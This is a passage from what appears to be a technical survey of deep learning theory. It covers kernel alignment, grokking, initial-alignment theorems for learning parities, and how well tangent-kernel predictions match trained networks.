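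Neural networks can get a similar benefit by reusing examples. The first step on an example changes the weights in proportion to its label. At the second step, the network's output on that example already depends on the label, so the gradient contains a nonlinear function of the label. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that the number of examples two-layer networks need to learn by gradient descent can scale with the generative exponent instead of the information exponent.

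Initial alignment is then a poor guide even to which targets are harder to learn. The targets z³ and z³ − 3z have initial alignments of order 1/d and 1/d³ respectively, but both have a generative exponent of 1.

The quadratic target z² has a generative exponent of 2, the same as its information exponent, so transforming its labels does not remove the logarithm from d log d. But *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) proves that gradient descent on a fixed dataset needs fewer examples than online training for a target of this kind, so reusing data must have some benefit besides transforming the labels.

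*Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that the information exponent no longer indicates how well gradient descent will do when the learner can choose its inputs. A single exponent can also leave out too much when the target depends on several directions. A sum of equal quadratics along perpendicular directions stays the same when those directions are rotated within their subspace. The quadratic part of a target may therefore reveal the subspace but not the individual directions, which the network has to learn from higher-degree parts. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) analyses the quadratic and higher-degree parts together and obtains a bound for online gradient descent that grows only linearly with d, up to logarithmic factors.

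### A regression model with adjustable alignment

These results say how many examples a network needs, but not what its test error does along the way. Kumar and colleagues studied this in 2023 with a two-layer network and a quadratic target:

f(x) = (s/m) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h², and target ½(β·x)².

Here s is the output scale, m is the width, and only the incoming weights wᵢ are trained. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate, and β has length √d, so β·x is a standard normal variable. The target is purely quadratic, and ε controls how much of the network's activation is also quadratic.

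The gradient of the output with respect to wᵢ is (s/m)(1 + ε wᵢ·x)x. Leaving out an overall factor of s²/m, which the learning rate can absorb, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (x·x′) × average over units of (1 + ε wᵢ·x)(1 + ε wᵢ·x′).

In a wide network with standard normal starting weights, the average of wᵢ is zero and the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ is the identity matrix. The initial kernel is therefore

K₀(x, x′) = x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)².

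The eigenvalue of a quadratic function such as x₁x₂ comes from multiplying the function by K₀(x, x′) and averaging over x. Only the term 2ε²x₁x₂x₁′x₂′ from the squared inner product survives. Since the average of x₁²x₂² is 1/d², the result is (2ε²/d²)x₁′x₂′, and the eigenvalue is 2ε²/d². The paper's main text prints 2ε/d², but the derivation in its appendix also gives ε². Halving ε therefore divides this eigenvalue by four.

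| Eigenfunctions | How many | Eigenvalue | Value for d = 100, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions | d | 1/d | 0.01 |
| \|x\|² | 1 | ε²(1 + 2/d)/d | 0.00255 |
| Other quadratic functions | d(d + 1)/2 − 1 | 2ε²/d² | 0.00005 |

The target is the sum of ½|x|² and a function in the last row. In high dimensions |x|² is close to 1, so the first part is little more than the target's mean. It accounts for about a third of the target's power, and kernel regression can learn it from around d examples. The second part accounts for the other two thirds, and the kernel learns it 200 times more slowly than linear functions when d = 100 and ε = 0.5.

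Without centring, the alignment works out to

A(f) = ε²(1 + 8/d)/(4d).

With d = 100, about 96% of this comes from the |x|² part, so the uncentred score mostly measures how well the kernel fits the mean. It still ranks different values of ε correctly because both parts are proportional to ε².

Kumar and colleagues estimate the number of examples that kernel regression needs as the inverse of the quadratic eigenvalue, which is d²/(2ε²) with the corrected formula. This estimate is reasonable with a fixed ridge or limited training time. But if training runs to the end with no ridge and no noise, the number of examples needed does not depend on ε. The kernel can express only linear and quadratic functions, which have d(d + 3)/2 coefficients in total. The same number of examples, 5,150 when d = 100, is normally enough to determine the target exactly for any nonzero ε. A smaller ε then only makes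 training slower.

### Three sources of test error

The network's output depends on its weights only through two averages over the hidden units: w̄, the average of wᵢ, and M, the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ. It can be written as

f(x) = s w̄·x + (sε/2) xᵀMx.

Subtracting this from the target and averaging the square over Gaussian inputs splits the test error into three parts:

E = ¼(|β|²/d − sε tr(M)/d)² + ‖sεM − ββᵀ‖²_F/(2d²) + s²|w̄|²/d,

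where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries.

The first term measures whether the quadratic part of the output has the right overall size, and the second measures whether it points in the right direction. The third is the error from any linear function the network has learned, since the target has no linear part. The total is zero when w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(sε). If training subtracts the starting output, the formula applies to the changes in w̄ and M instead.

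### Delayed generalisation

In this model, the training error can fall long before the test error does. Researchers call this delay grokking and first noticed it in networks learning modular arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to the network starting in the lazy regime with a poorly aligned kernel and learning features only later.

At first, the network mostly learns linear functions, because their eigenvalues are much larger. No linear function is correlated with the target over the whole distribution, but on a small training set one can fit part of the labels by chance. With twice as many examples as input dimensions, the best linear fit typically removes about half of the squared training error. This fit does not generalise to new inputs, so the training error falls while the test error rises. In one run, the decomposition showed the linear term rising first. The quadratic part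 of the output began to line up with the target after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, which brought the test error down.

With ε fixed, increasing the output scale s lengthened the delay, and a small enough s removed it. When s was very large, the final test error was high because the network stayed close to regression with its initial kernel. With s fixed, reducing ε also lengthened the delay, and when ε was large, the test error fell almost at once.

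Networks with a smaller ε, and so worse initial alignment, eventually reached a lower test error. Kumar and colleagues say this is because a network with poor initial features has to learn better ones. The result is a clear counterexample to ranking final errors by initial alignment, but it does not isolate the effect of alignment. The quadratic part of the output is proportional to sε, so lowering ε also reduces the scale of the only part that can fit the target. This makes training less lazy, as lowering s would.

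Another experiment changed the alignment without changing the network. Kumar and colleagues replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix on Gaussian inputs:

| Eigenvector used as labels | Initial alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | high | training and test error fell together |
| 70th | intermediate | test error fell after a delay |
| 100th | low | the network did not generalise |

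Here worse alignment led to worse results, as the weak form of the claim predicts. With enough extra examples, though, the delay disappeared for each eigenvector tested, and the network could learn some labels it had previously failed to learn.

The quadratic target showed the same dependence on the number of training examples. With 50 examples the network never generalised, and the error came mainly from the linear term. With 120 it generalised after a delay, and with 500 the training and test errors fell together. The theory predicts a delay at intermediate sizes because a network that learns features needs on the order of d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, while its initial kernel needs on the order of d². In that range, the initial kernel fits the training data without generalising, but there is enough data to find a solution that generalises. With more data, a function that fits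 the training set must also be nearly right on other inputs.

Kumar and colleagues also added a small part of the final solution to the starting weights, which improved the initial alignment and removed the early rise in test error. Delays also appeared for targets with several directions and for Hermite polynomials of degree 3 and 4. In discussing these targets, the paper equates a simple polynomial's information exponent with its degree, which is correct for Hermite polynomials but not for z³.

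Researchers had previously explained grokking as the result of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, slowly moving the network to a solution with smaller weights. Kumar and colleagues found delays without weight decay in both polynomial regression and modular addition, and the weights grew during training. They argue that large starting weights cause delays in the same way as a large s, and that weight decay can end the lazy phase by forcing the kernel to change. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising s from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. Changing s also controlled the delay on MNIST and in networks trained to imitate another network.

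### Kernels that change before the test error falls

In *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) found that in image classification the NTK moved well away from its initial value before test performance improved. This conflicts with the view that grokking is a switch from lazy training to feature learning, under which the kernel should stay nearly fixed until the test error starts to fall. The improvement coincided with a rapid change in the geometry of the network's representations, which made the classes easier to separate.

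Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, extended this objection to modular addition, the composition of permutations, and sparse parity, using both fully connected networks and transformers. They measured how many random dimensions of the last hidden layer are needed to separate the classes, with a lower number meaning a better-organised representation. About 20% to 80% of the total fall in this number on training inputs, and 5% to 50% of the fall on test inputs, happened before test accuracy began its late rise.

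They propose that the representation improves slowly throughout training, while the final layer adapts quickly to the training examples. Before generalisation, the last layer's kernel was much more aligned with the labels on training inputs than on test inputs. In the permutation task, this difference was largest around when training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank as test accuracy rose. The difference was much smaller in versions of the tasks where generalisation was not delayed.

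Kumar and colleagues reported that alignment rose steadily during polynomial regression, but Chou and colleagues found that it sometimes rose and fell. The later measurements cover only the last layer's kernel, on classification tasks, so they do not contradict the polynomial regression result, but they show that alignment does not always rise steadily during grokking.

Chou and colleagues also question whether every reported delay reflects the late discovery of good features. In a well-known MNIST example, which used starting weights several times their normal size and only 1,000 training images, the representation got worse early in training. Both this deterioration and the delay disappeared with normal starting weights and 10,000 images.

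These findings rule out a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay frozen until the test error falls. They are weaker evidence against the idea that *useful* features arrive late, because a kernel can change a great deal without helping generalisation, as the experiments with shuffled labels showed. Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues found in *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task* (2024) that the NTK's eigenfunctions did not generalise during the early overfitting phase, but its top eigenfunctions later aligned with the inputs that determine the label. This is consistent with a kernel that changes gradually but helps generalisation only near the end.

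Kumar and colleagues had already concluded that a transition from lazy training to feature learning is sufficient for delayed generalisation, but not necessary. Their transformer, trained with weight decay and an adaptive optimiser, moved away from its linear approximation early in training, but its generalisation was still delayed.

The evidence better supports the role of the output scale. In five of Chou and colleagues' six combinations of task and architecture, the version without a delay used a smaller output scale, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. However, Chou and colleagues usually changed the amount of training data as well, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of scale.

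Only the polynomial model and the eigenvector labels provide evidence that initial alignment affects the delay, because the tests on MNIST, transformers and imitation varied the output scale but not the alignment. In the polynomial model, the initial kernel correctly predicts that the network will first learn a linear function that does not generalise. It does not predict the final test error, which depends on how the kernel changes afterwards.

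## Whether some initial alignment is necessary

Networks that change their kernel can learn targets with which the initial kernel is poorly aligned, but they may still need some alignment to start. If the starting output is zero, A(f) is the squared length of the loss gradient, so when alignment is zero, the gradient is zero and gradient descent does not move. A tiny alignment can be almost as bad, because the noise in a gradient estimated from examples may hide it. Several theorems make this argument precise, but networks can learn from zero alignment when the theorems' conditions fail.

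### Correlation with single neurons

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, defined a score called the initial alignment, or INAL. For a neuron with output h(x), take the average of f(x)h(x) over the inputs, square it, and average the result over the random starting weights. The INAL is the largest value for any neuron in the network:

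INAL(f) = max over neurons of [average over starting weights of (average over x of f(x)h(x))²].

A(f) uses the gradients of the network's output, while the INAL uses the outputs of its neurons. The two overlap in a two-layer network. In the NTK parametrisation, the gradient with respect to an outgoing weight is the hidden unit's activation divided by √m, where m is the width. The outgoing weights therefore add to A(f) the average squared correlation between the target and a hidden unit, which in a wide network is the INAL. The incoming weights add a non-negative amount. In deeper networks the scores can differ more, because A(f) sums contributions from all the weights and the INAL uses only the neuron that correlates best with the target. The INAL also averages over starting weights, so it describes an initialisation scheme rather than one particular draw.

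### The theorem and its conditions

Abbe and colleagues studied functions of d bits, where each bit and the function's value are 1 or −1. They call an INAL negligible if it falls faster than every fixed power of 1/d as d grows. If a function's INAL is negligible, they proved, fully connected networks cannot learn a padded version of the function, in the sense that the correlation between their guesses and the labels stays negligible. The result has four conditions:

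- The inputs are uniformly random bits.
- The padding consists of irrelevant bits, enough to bring the total to d^(1+ε) for some fixed ε above zero.
- The network's size is at most polynomial in d, and its starting weights are independent draws from one distribution.
- Training is noisy gradient descent, which clips very large gradient components and adds Gaussian noise to all of them, and the number of steps is at most polynomial in d.

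The theorem uses the INAL of a single neuron whose weights and bias are Gaussian with variance 1/d. The neuron's activation can be ReLU, the sign function or many others, and the conclusion then holds for fully connected networks with any activation. The neuron's activation cannot be a polynomial, because a neuron with a cubic activation, for example, has exactly zero correlation with the product of four bits, even though gradient descent can learn such products.

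### Why negligible alignment blocks learning

The proof begins with the parity of k bits. A neuron computes g(w·x + b), and expanding g as a power series gives a term proportional to w₁w₂⋯w_k x₁x₂⋯x_k. Each weight is of order 1/√d, so the neuron's squared correlation with this parity is of order d⁻ᵏ. For some activations that term vanishes, such as ReLU when k is odd and at least 3. The next term, which has the bias as an extra factor, then gives a squared correlation of order d^−(k+1). In both cases the squared correlation is a fixed power of 1/d and therefore not negligible.

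For a general target, the parities contribute separately. If v_S is the target's coefficient for the parity of the bits in S, then

INAL(f) = Σ v_S² × INAL(parity of S),

which has the same form as A(f) = Σ λᵢvᵢ². If the sum is negligible, the target's power in parities of up to k bits must be negligible too, for every fixed k. Almost all its power is then in parities of many bits.

A fully connected network with independent, identically distributed starting weights treats all input positions alike, so if it can learn a function, it can learn any copy made by shuffling the positions equally well. Padding makes two random copies almost uncorrelated, because a parity in one copy can match a parity in the other only if all its bits are among the other copy's relevant bits. With 100 relevant bits out of 10,000, the chance of this is at most 10⁻²⁰ for a parity of ten bits.

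An earlier theorem by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon completes the argument. When many targets are nearly uncorrelated with one another, any single function can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. This limit applies to the functions that make up the network's gradient. For most copies, the label-dependent part of the gradient is therefore smaller than the added noise, so training gives almost no information about which copy generated the labels.

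The symmetry argument works only with the padding, because shuffling the input positions does not change the parity of all d bits, so that function has only one copy. Abbe and colleagues mention a case with starting weights of ±1 and a cosine activation in which gradient descent learns the full parity but not the version padded to 2d bits.

The theorem separates powers of 1/d from anything smaller, but it is of little use for particular numbers. Suppose the INAL is of order d⁻ᶜ and padding brings the input to d² bits. The bound on the final correlation is then d^(−(c−1)/8), multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of steps and with the square root of the number of connections. For d = 100 and c = 9, the power of d is 0.01. But the network then has 10,000 inputs and so at least 10,000 connections, and the square root of that number, at least 100, is enough alone to cancel the 0.01.

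A large INAL does not guarantee high accuracy either. Suppose the label is x₁ when x₂ = 1, and the product of the other d − 2 bits when x₂ = −1. Half of the target's power is in the terms x₁ and x₁x₂, so its INAL is large, and a network can reach 75% accuracy by learning x₁ for the x₂ = 1 case and guessing when x₂ = −1. To do better, it has to learn a parity of nearly all the bits, which is far harder for most networks.

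### Experiments on six tasks

The INAL can be estimated from labelled examples, without a formula for the target. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues estimated it for three functions of 100 bits, using a two-layer ReLU network with Gaussian starting weights, and then trained the network for 100 epochs on each:

- the majority vote of all 100 bits;
- the 9-staircase, which is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₉;
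- the 3-parity x₁x₂x₃.

The estimates for the staircase and the 3-parity were about a twentieth of the estimate for the majority vote, and the network did not reach good test accuracy on either.

These results agree with the general idea but do not test the theorem, because neither hard function has negligible INAL. The staircase has a correlation of 0.27 with x₁ alone, and gradient descent can learn a product of three bits in polynomial time. The failures therefore result from too little training.

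The estimate for the 3-parity was probably mostly sampling error. The expansion used in the proof gives an INAL of about 0.0016 for the majority vote and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the 3-parity, a ratio of roughly a million. Sample estimates of the INAL are biased upward, as those of A(f) are, and with 10,000 inputs this bias adds about 0.00005 on average.

Abbe and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network, which the theorem does not cover, on three pairs of CIFAR classes (cats and dogs, birds and deer, and frogs and trucks). Test accuracy differed clearly between pairs when the INAL did. This is weak evidence, because a score unrelated to difficulty would rank three tasks correctly one time in six.

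### The advantage a tangent kernel must have

Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, asked whether gradient descent can succeed when the initial kernel does no better than guessing. With labels of ±1 and half the squared error as the loss, always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5. They call any improvement on this loss an "edge".

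One of their theorems applies to any differentiable model whose starting output is zero, and it needs neither random bits nor padding. Suppose each gradient estimate may be wrong by up to τ, and gradient descent is certain to beat the zero prediction whatever those errors are. Then regression with the initial kernel must be able to achieve an edge of at least

τ²/(2C²),

where C² is an upper limit on the squared length of the output's gradient plus the squared output.

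If the true gradient at the start were shorter than τ, an estimate of zero would be within the allowed error, and training might never change the parameters. The gradient must therefore have length at least τ, so A(f) is at least τ² when the starting output is zero. The linear approximation has the same gradient at the start, so a gradient step of the right length lowers its loss by at least τ²/(2C²).

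With n training examples, τ is roughly C/√n, so the required improvement is only about 1/(2n). For a million examples, that is 0.0000005 on a loss of 0.5.

### Why a trace can be enough

Malach and colleagues built a learning problem in which the kernel's edge is tiny and the network's final error is zero. In its simplest version, the label is the product of two of the d input bits. The bits are fair coin tosses in most examples, but in a fraction α of the examples each bit has an average of ½. As a result, the label has correlation α/2 with each of the two relevant bits and α/8 with every other bit.

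The model starts as the linear function 2θ·x with θ = 0. Once any weight passes a threshold, a fixed component takes over and outputs the product of all the bits whose weights have passed that threshold. One gradient step lifts the two relevant weights past the threshold and leaves the others below it, after which the model computes the label exactly. The initial kernel, 4x·x′, can produce only linear functions, with a loss of at least 0.5 − α/2, which is 0.495 when α = 0.01.

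A plain linear model 2θ·x has the same initial kernel, and so the same alignment with this target. Its loss stays at or above 0.495 however many examples it is trained on, while the other model's loss can reach zero. Any score computed only from the initial kernel and the target is therefore the same for both models.

Alignment does affect how many examples the successful model needs. With α = 0.01, the model has to distinguish a correlation of 0.005 from one of 0.00125. The error in a correlation estimated from n examples is about 1/√n, so the model is likely to choose the wrong bits with 10,000 examples, where the error is 0.01, and the right ones with ten million, where it is 0.0003. Multiplying α by ten multiplies A(f) by 100 and divides the number of examples needed by 100. The model does no better than guessing below that number and has zero error above it, so alignment indicates roughly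 how many examples are needed before the error drops, but not what the error is afterwards.

The fixed component makes this model artificial, but Malach and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden units. When some of the data had biased bits, the network learned a parity of seven bits, although no kernel with as many features as its NTK could do much better than guessing.

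### Learning from zero alignment

The theorem fails if the starting output is not zero. In another example from Malach and colleagues, most inputs are random bits labelled with the parity of an unknown subset. A small fraction α of the examples share one input, which has 1 at every position in the subset and −1 elsewhere, and their labels are uniformly random. No bit correlates with the labels, and A(f) is exactly zero for their model.

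The model starts with an output of −1 on every input. The gradient of the loss is the average of (f₀(x) − y)∇f₀(x). The term containing the label y vanishes, but the term containing f₀ remains and depends on the average of each bit. That average is α for bits in the subset and −α for the others, so one gradient step separates the two groups and brings the loss down to at most α. No polynomial-size kernel chosen without knowing the input distribution can guarantee more than an exponentially small edge on this family of tasks.

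Some alignment is still necessary, though not at the starting weights. Malach and colleagues considered training the same model on the same inputs with every label set to zero, which gives a path that depends on the inputs but not on the real labels. They proved, for squared loss, that if training on the real labels succeeds, the tangent kernels along this path must have an edge on average. If none of these kernels had an edge on the target, training on the real labels might follow the same path and end in the same place.

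### Parities of nearly all the bits

These theorems do not settle whether a network can learn the parity of all d bits. Kernel regression with a fully connected network's initial kernel needs exponentially many examples to learn it. But the 2022 theorem does not cover the unpadded version, and Malach and colleagues allow worst-case gradient errors, whereas sampling errors are random. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that whether a network can learn this function depends on the distribution of its starting weights.

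If a hidden unit's incoming weights are all 1 or −1, the number of positions at which w and x differ is (d − w·x)/2. Each difference reverses the sign of the product, so

x₁x₂⋯x_d = w₁w₂⋯w_d × (−1)^((d − w·x)/2).

The full parity therefore depends on x only through w·x, the unit's input. With a suitable bias, the squared correlation between the unit's ReLU output and the parity falls only as 1/d. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network with on the order of d⁴ hidden units then classifies every input correctly, with high probability, after one gradient step on its outgoing weights. They used the correlation loss, which is minus the product of the label and the output. For a parity that leaves out a fixed number of bits, a width on the order of a larger power of d is enough.

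Gaussian weights have unequal sizes, so w·x no longer gives the number of positions where w and x differ in sign, as it does with weights of ±1. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) considered a unit that outputs 1 if w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. They showed that its squared correlation with a parity of k bits, averaged over Gaussian weights, is below 6 exp(−k/4). For the full parity of 101 bits, this bound is less than 10⁻¹⁰, while the squared correlation with weights of ±1 is about 0.0016.

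Abbe and colleagues proved that such small correlations prevent learning. They define the gradient alignment as the squared length of the difference between the average gradient with the true labels and with coin-toss labels, averaged over the starting weights. For the correlation loss this is the average of A(f). Suppose it is at most ε at the starting weights, and stays so after adding as much Gaussian noise as T steps of noisy gradient descent could accumulate. Then the accuracy after T steps is at most

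½ + T√ε/(2τ),

where τ is now the standard deviation of the noise added to the gradient. With 1,000 steps, τ = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻²⁰, the accuracy cannot exceed 50.005%. With ε = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives a limit far above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

The proof compares training on the true labels with training on random coin-toss labels. If the gradient alignment is tiny, the added noise hides the difference at each step, and the two runs produce nearly the same distribution of weights. The argument therefore needs no shuffled copies or padding. For two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights, the gradient alignment with any parity of at least half the bits is exponentially small in d. The accuracy then stays exponentially close to 50% unless the width, the number of steps or another setting is exponentially large.

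Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar result a month later for any fixed parity of enough bits. With 1,000 hidden units, 2,000 inputs, 1,000 steps and noise of standard deviation 1, their theorem applies only to parities of about 1,660 bits or more. Both results for networks use a loss that is linear in the output. For squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir proved failure only for a single neuron and left wider networks as an open problem.

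Experiments suggest that the failure is more general. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the parity of 50 bits, using the hinge loss and starting weights of ±1 plus Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, though the network still learned something at standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. With 100 or more bits, it failed even at those levels. It also failed on 50 bits when the starting weights were −2, −1, 1 or 2, or when a fifth or more of the ±1 weights were set to zero. A two-layer network trained on squared loss behaved similarly. In theory, the full parity remains learnable if the noise is at most of order 1/d and becomes unlearnable with the correlation loss above some constant level, but it is not known what happens between these levels.

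For parities of three or five bits out of 50, the choice between ±1 and Gaussian initial weights made no significant difference. The hard part of these tasks is finding the relevant bits, and no independent, identically distributed initial weights help with that.

### Correlated and repeated examples

Most of these barriers assume that training uses gradients averaged over independent inputs. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026) studied inputs that form a random walk, each differing from the last in at most one bit. Each input on its own is still uniformly random, so A(f) is the same as for independent inputs.

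Their loss compares the change in the label between consecutive inputs with the change in the network's prediction. The label can change only when a relevant bit flips, so the first gradient step picks out the relevant bits. For any fixed k, a two-layer ReLU network trained one layer at a time can then learn a function of k bits from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, provided that each of the k bits has enough influence on the label. With independent inputs, standard gradient methods need a number of examples that is a power of d, with an exponent that grows with k. Cornacchia and colleagues proved that a similar barrier applies even on the random walk to large-batch gradient descent with ordinary losses such as squared error, which compare one prediction with one label at a time.

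Repeating examples can also speed up learning without improving alignment. Liu, Goel and colleagues (*Less Data, Faster Training*, 2026) trained two-layer networks on parities of 6 bits out of 20. Gradient descent on a fixed set of 16,384 examples converged in 1,500 steps, while training on all 1,048,576 possible inputs took more than 2,000 steps, each using 64 times as much data.

Training first on a small set with random labels, which contain no information about the target, gave a similar speed-up. Liu and colleagues attribute this to chance correlations in small samples. In their account, these correlations make the outgoing weights grow faster, which increases the gradients for the incoming weights, where the network has to learn which bits matter. Adjusting each layer's learning rate or the starting size of its weights removed much of the advantage of small datasets. The time a network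 takes to learn a parity therefore depends on the balance between its layers as well as on its initial alignment with the target.

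## Tests on trained networks

Researchers can use K₀ to predict how large a trained network's test error will be and which of several targets it will learn first or best. Predicted errors have matched measured errors mainly in the lazy regime, on fairly small regression problems. Predictions of order have held up more widely, including in networks whose kernels change a great deal during training.

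### Predicted errors in wide networks

Simon and colleagues tested the error formula on fully connected ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. They used the NTK parametrisation and subtracted each network's initial output. The inputs came from a circle of 256 evenly spaced points, the corners of a hypercube (strings of bits), a sphere, and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The targets were eigenfunctions of the kernel on the circle, hypercube and sphere, and class labels of ±1 on the images. They kept the architecture fixed and varied the target and the number of examples n.

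The tests compared the formula's predictions with exact kernel regression and trained networks on each task, repeating the synthetic experiments 30 times and the image experiments 15 times. The predictions of learnability and squared error agreed well with the networks in every case. Agreement was worse at higher learning rates, as expected for a theory that assumes very small steps.

The image predictions needed a correction. Simon and colleagues computed the eigenvalues and coefficients from about 10,000 images, so the formula gives the average error over all of them, including the n training images. The network fits the training images almost perfectly, so this average is lower than the error on new images. If 2,000 of the 10,000 images are used for training, for example, the error on new images is 25% higher than the average.

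The networks also matched some of the theory's less obvious predictions. On a circle of ten points, the learnabilities of the ten eigenfunctions summed to about n for networks of various depths and activation functions. On hard eigenfunctions, the networks' error rose with the first few training examples, as the formula predicts. When Simon and colleagues plotted learnability against λ/κ, the results for all three synthetic domains, with 8 or 64 examples, fell on the same S-shaped curve.

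To test the effect of width, they trained progressively narrower networks, down to 20 units per layer, on four eigenfunctions of the eight-bit hypercube. The predictions remained informative down to a width of 50. At every width, the networks learned the lower-frequency eigenfunctions better, so the order held even in networks too narrow for accurate predictions of error. However, the problem is small, since the hypercube has only 256 corners, and even the narrowest network had about 1,400 weights.

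### When finite width starts to matter

Good agreement at one sample size does not guarantee good agreement at larger ones. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained ReLU networks on polynomials of a single direction on a sphere, varying the number of examples, the width and the output scale. For their main learning curves, they trained 400 networks at each setting, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 random initialisations. The polynomials were spherical harmonics, so they were again eigenfunctions of the infinite-width kernel.

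Lazy networks always had a higher test error than regression with the infinite-width kernel. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks with different starting weights removed much of the difference, which shows that it came from the randomness of the initial kernel. This randomness adds an error of order 1/m, where m is the width. The infinite-width kernel's error on this task falls as 1/n², where n is the number of training examples. The two errors are comparable when n is of order √m, and the experiments confirmed this scaling. Quadrupling the width therefore only doubles the number of examples at which the infinite-width prediction starts to fail.

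This is compatible with the close agreement that Simon and colleagues found at width 500. An extra error of 0.002 is barely noticeable when the predicted error is 0.5 but is 20 times a predicted error of 0.0001, so finite width matters most on the tasks that the kernel learns best.

Networks with a small output scale, which learn features, had lower error than the infinite-width kernel over an intermediate range of n, because their kernels had become more aligned with the target. With enough data they also did worse than the infinite-width kernel, but at larger n than lazy networks did. At every output scale, regression with the network's final kernel closely reproduced the network's test error.

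### A guarantee for the early part of training

Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, proved how closely a finite network with finite data follows the ideal kernel dynamics, in which the error in mode i shrinks as exp(−λᵢt). Choose a stopping time T and a tolerance ε. Up to logarithmic factors, a width of order T⁴/ε² and a number of examples of order T²/ε² are enough to ensure, with high probability, that the mean squared gap between the network and the ideal dynamics is at most εt² at every time t up to T. Within the top k eigenfunctions, the gap is at most

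ε × ((1 − exp(−λₖt))/λₖ)².

The fraction (1 − exp(−λₖt))/λₖ starts out close to t but never exceeds 1/λₖ. The bound is therefore tightest for the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, which the network also learns first.

This proof covers the error on the whole input distribution, whereas several earlier proofs tracked it only on the training inputs. Many earlier proofs also needed the network's width to grow as a power of n, the number of training examples. Here, the width only has to grow in proportion to n for a fixed stopping time. The proof bounds the error from using n examples in place of the full distribution, which is small because most of the network's weight directions hardly affect its output at initialisation. It also bounds the error from changes in the kernel, which are slow in a wide network.

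The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained by gradient flow on squared loss. It requires a bounded target, a starting output of zero and a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU. Learning the top k eigenfunctions to a given accuracy takes a time of order 1/λₖ, and the guarantee requires a width of order λₖ⁻⁸ and a number of examples of order λₖ⁻⁶. Halving the eigenvalue therefore multiplies the required width by 256 and the required number of examples by 64. In practice, the theorem supports a prediction about which functions a network learns first, but provides little information about its error at the end of training. It also does not cover the later period in which the kernel adapts to the target.

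### Learning order in networks that learn features

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the kernel's order still holds when the kernel changes. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units in the maximal-update parametrisation, which keeps wide networks in the feature-learning regime. Each network learned a single Hermite polynomial of its inputs, which were either 200-dimensional Gaussian vectors with unequal variances or CIFAR-5m images. To check that the networks were learning features, they examined the first-layer weights on simple Gaussian tasks and found them concentrated on the inputs that the target used.

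Every training step used 1,024 new examples. Karkada and colleagues measured the training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate) until the squared error fell to 0.1, at which point the network has learned about 90% of a target of power 1. They compared this time with the eigenvalue that the Hermite ansatz gives for the NTK of a matching network.

The eigenvalue λ predicted training time well on both the Gaussian data and the images, but the scaling differed from that of a fixed kernel, where training time grows as 1/λ. Training time grew as 1/√λ in the feature-learning networks and roughly as λ^(−0.4) in networks with a much smaller output scale. The table shows what these rules imply.

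| Eigenvalue, relative to an easy target | Relative time, fixed kernel | Relative time, feature learning | Relative time, very small output scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 10 | 6 |
| 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 40 |

All three columns put the targets in the same order, but the fixed kernel greatly overestimates how much longer the hard ones take.

A two-layer linear network with small starting weights shows one way the square root can arise. Suppose the input x has variance γ and the target is x/√γ, which has power 1. The average product of the input and the target is √γ, so early in training the weights grow as exp(√γ t). The time to learn the target is therefore proportional to 1/√γ, apart from a logarithmic factor. With a fixed kernel proportional to x·x′, the eigenvalue is proportional to γ, so the learning time is proportional to 1/γ. Feature learning is faster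 for small γ because the kernel grows as the network learns. This calculation covers only linear targets, whereas the exponent in the experiments was the same for polynomials of different degrees.

The exponent of −½ did not change when Karkada and colleagues varied the depth, width, learning rate, batch size or input variances. Shallower networks took longer to learn every target, by about the same factor. With a large output scale, the exponent changed to −1, as the theory of lazy training predicts. One exception was the constant function, which took unusually long to learn, probably because these lazy runs used a very high learning rate. Karkada and colleagues suspect that the exponent of −0.4 would change with other settings, so it is less certain than the other two. They repeated the main experiments three times, and the results varied little, but they ran most of the checks only once.

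These networks saw new data at every step, so the experiment tests predictions of training time but not of the number of examples a network needs. The targets were also approximate eigenfunctions of the kernel, learned one at a time, so the order measured on these separate polynomials need not hold for the components of a single target such as z³, whose linear part makes its cubic part easier to learn.

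### Diffusion models and memorisation

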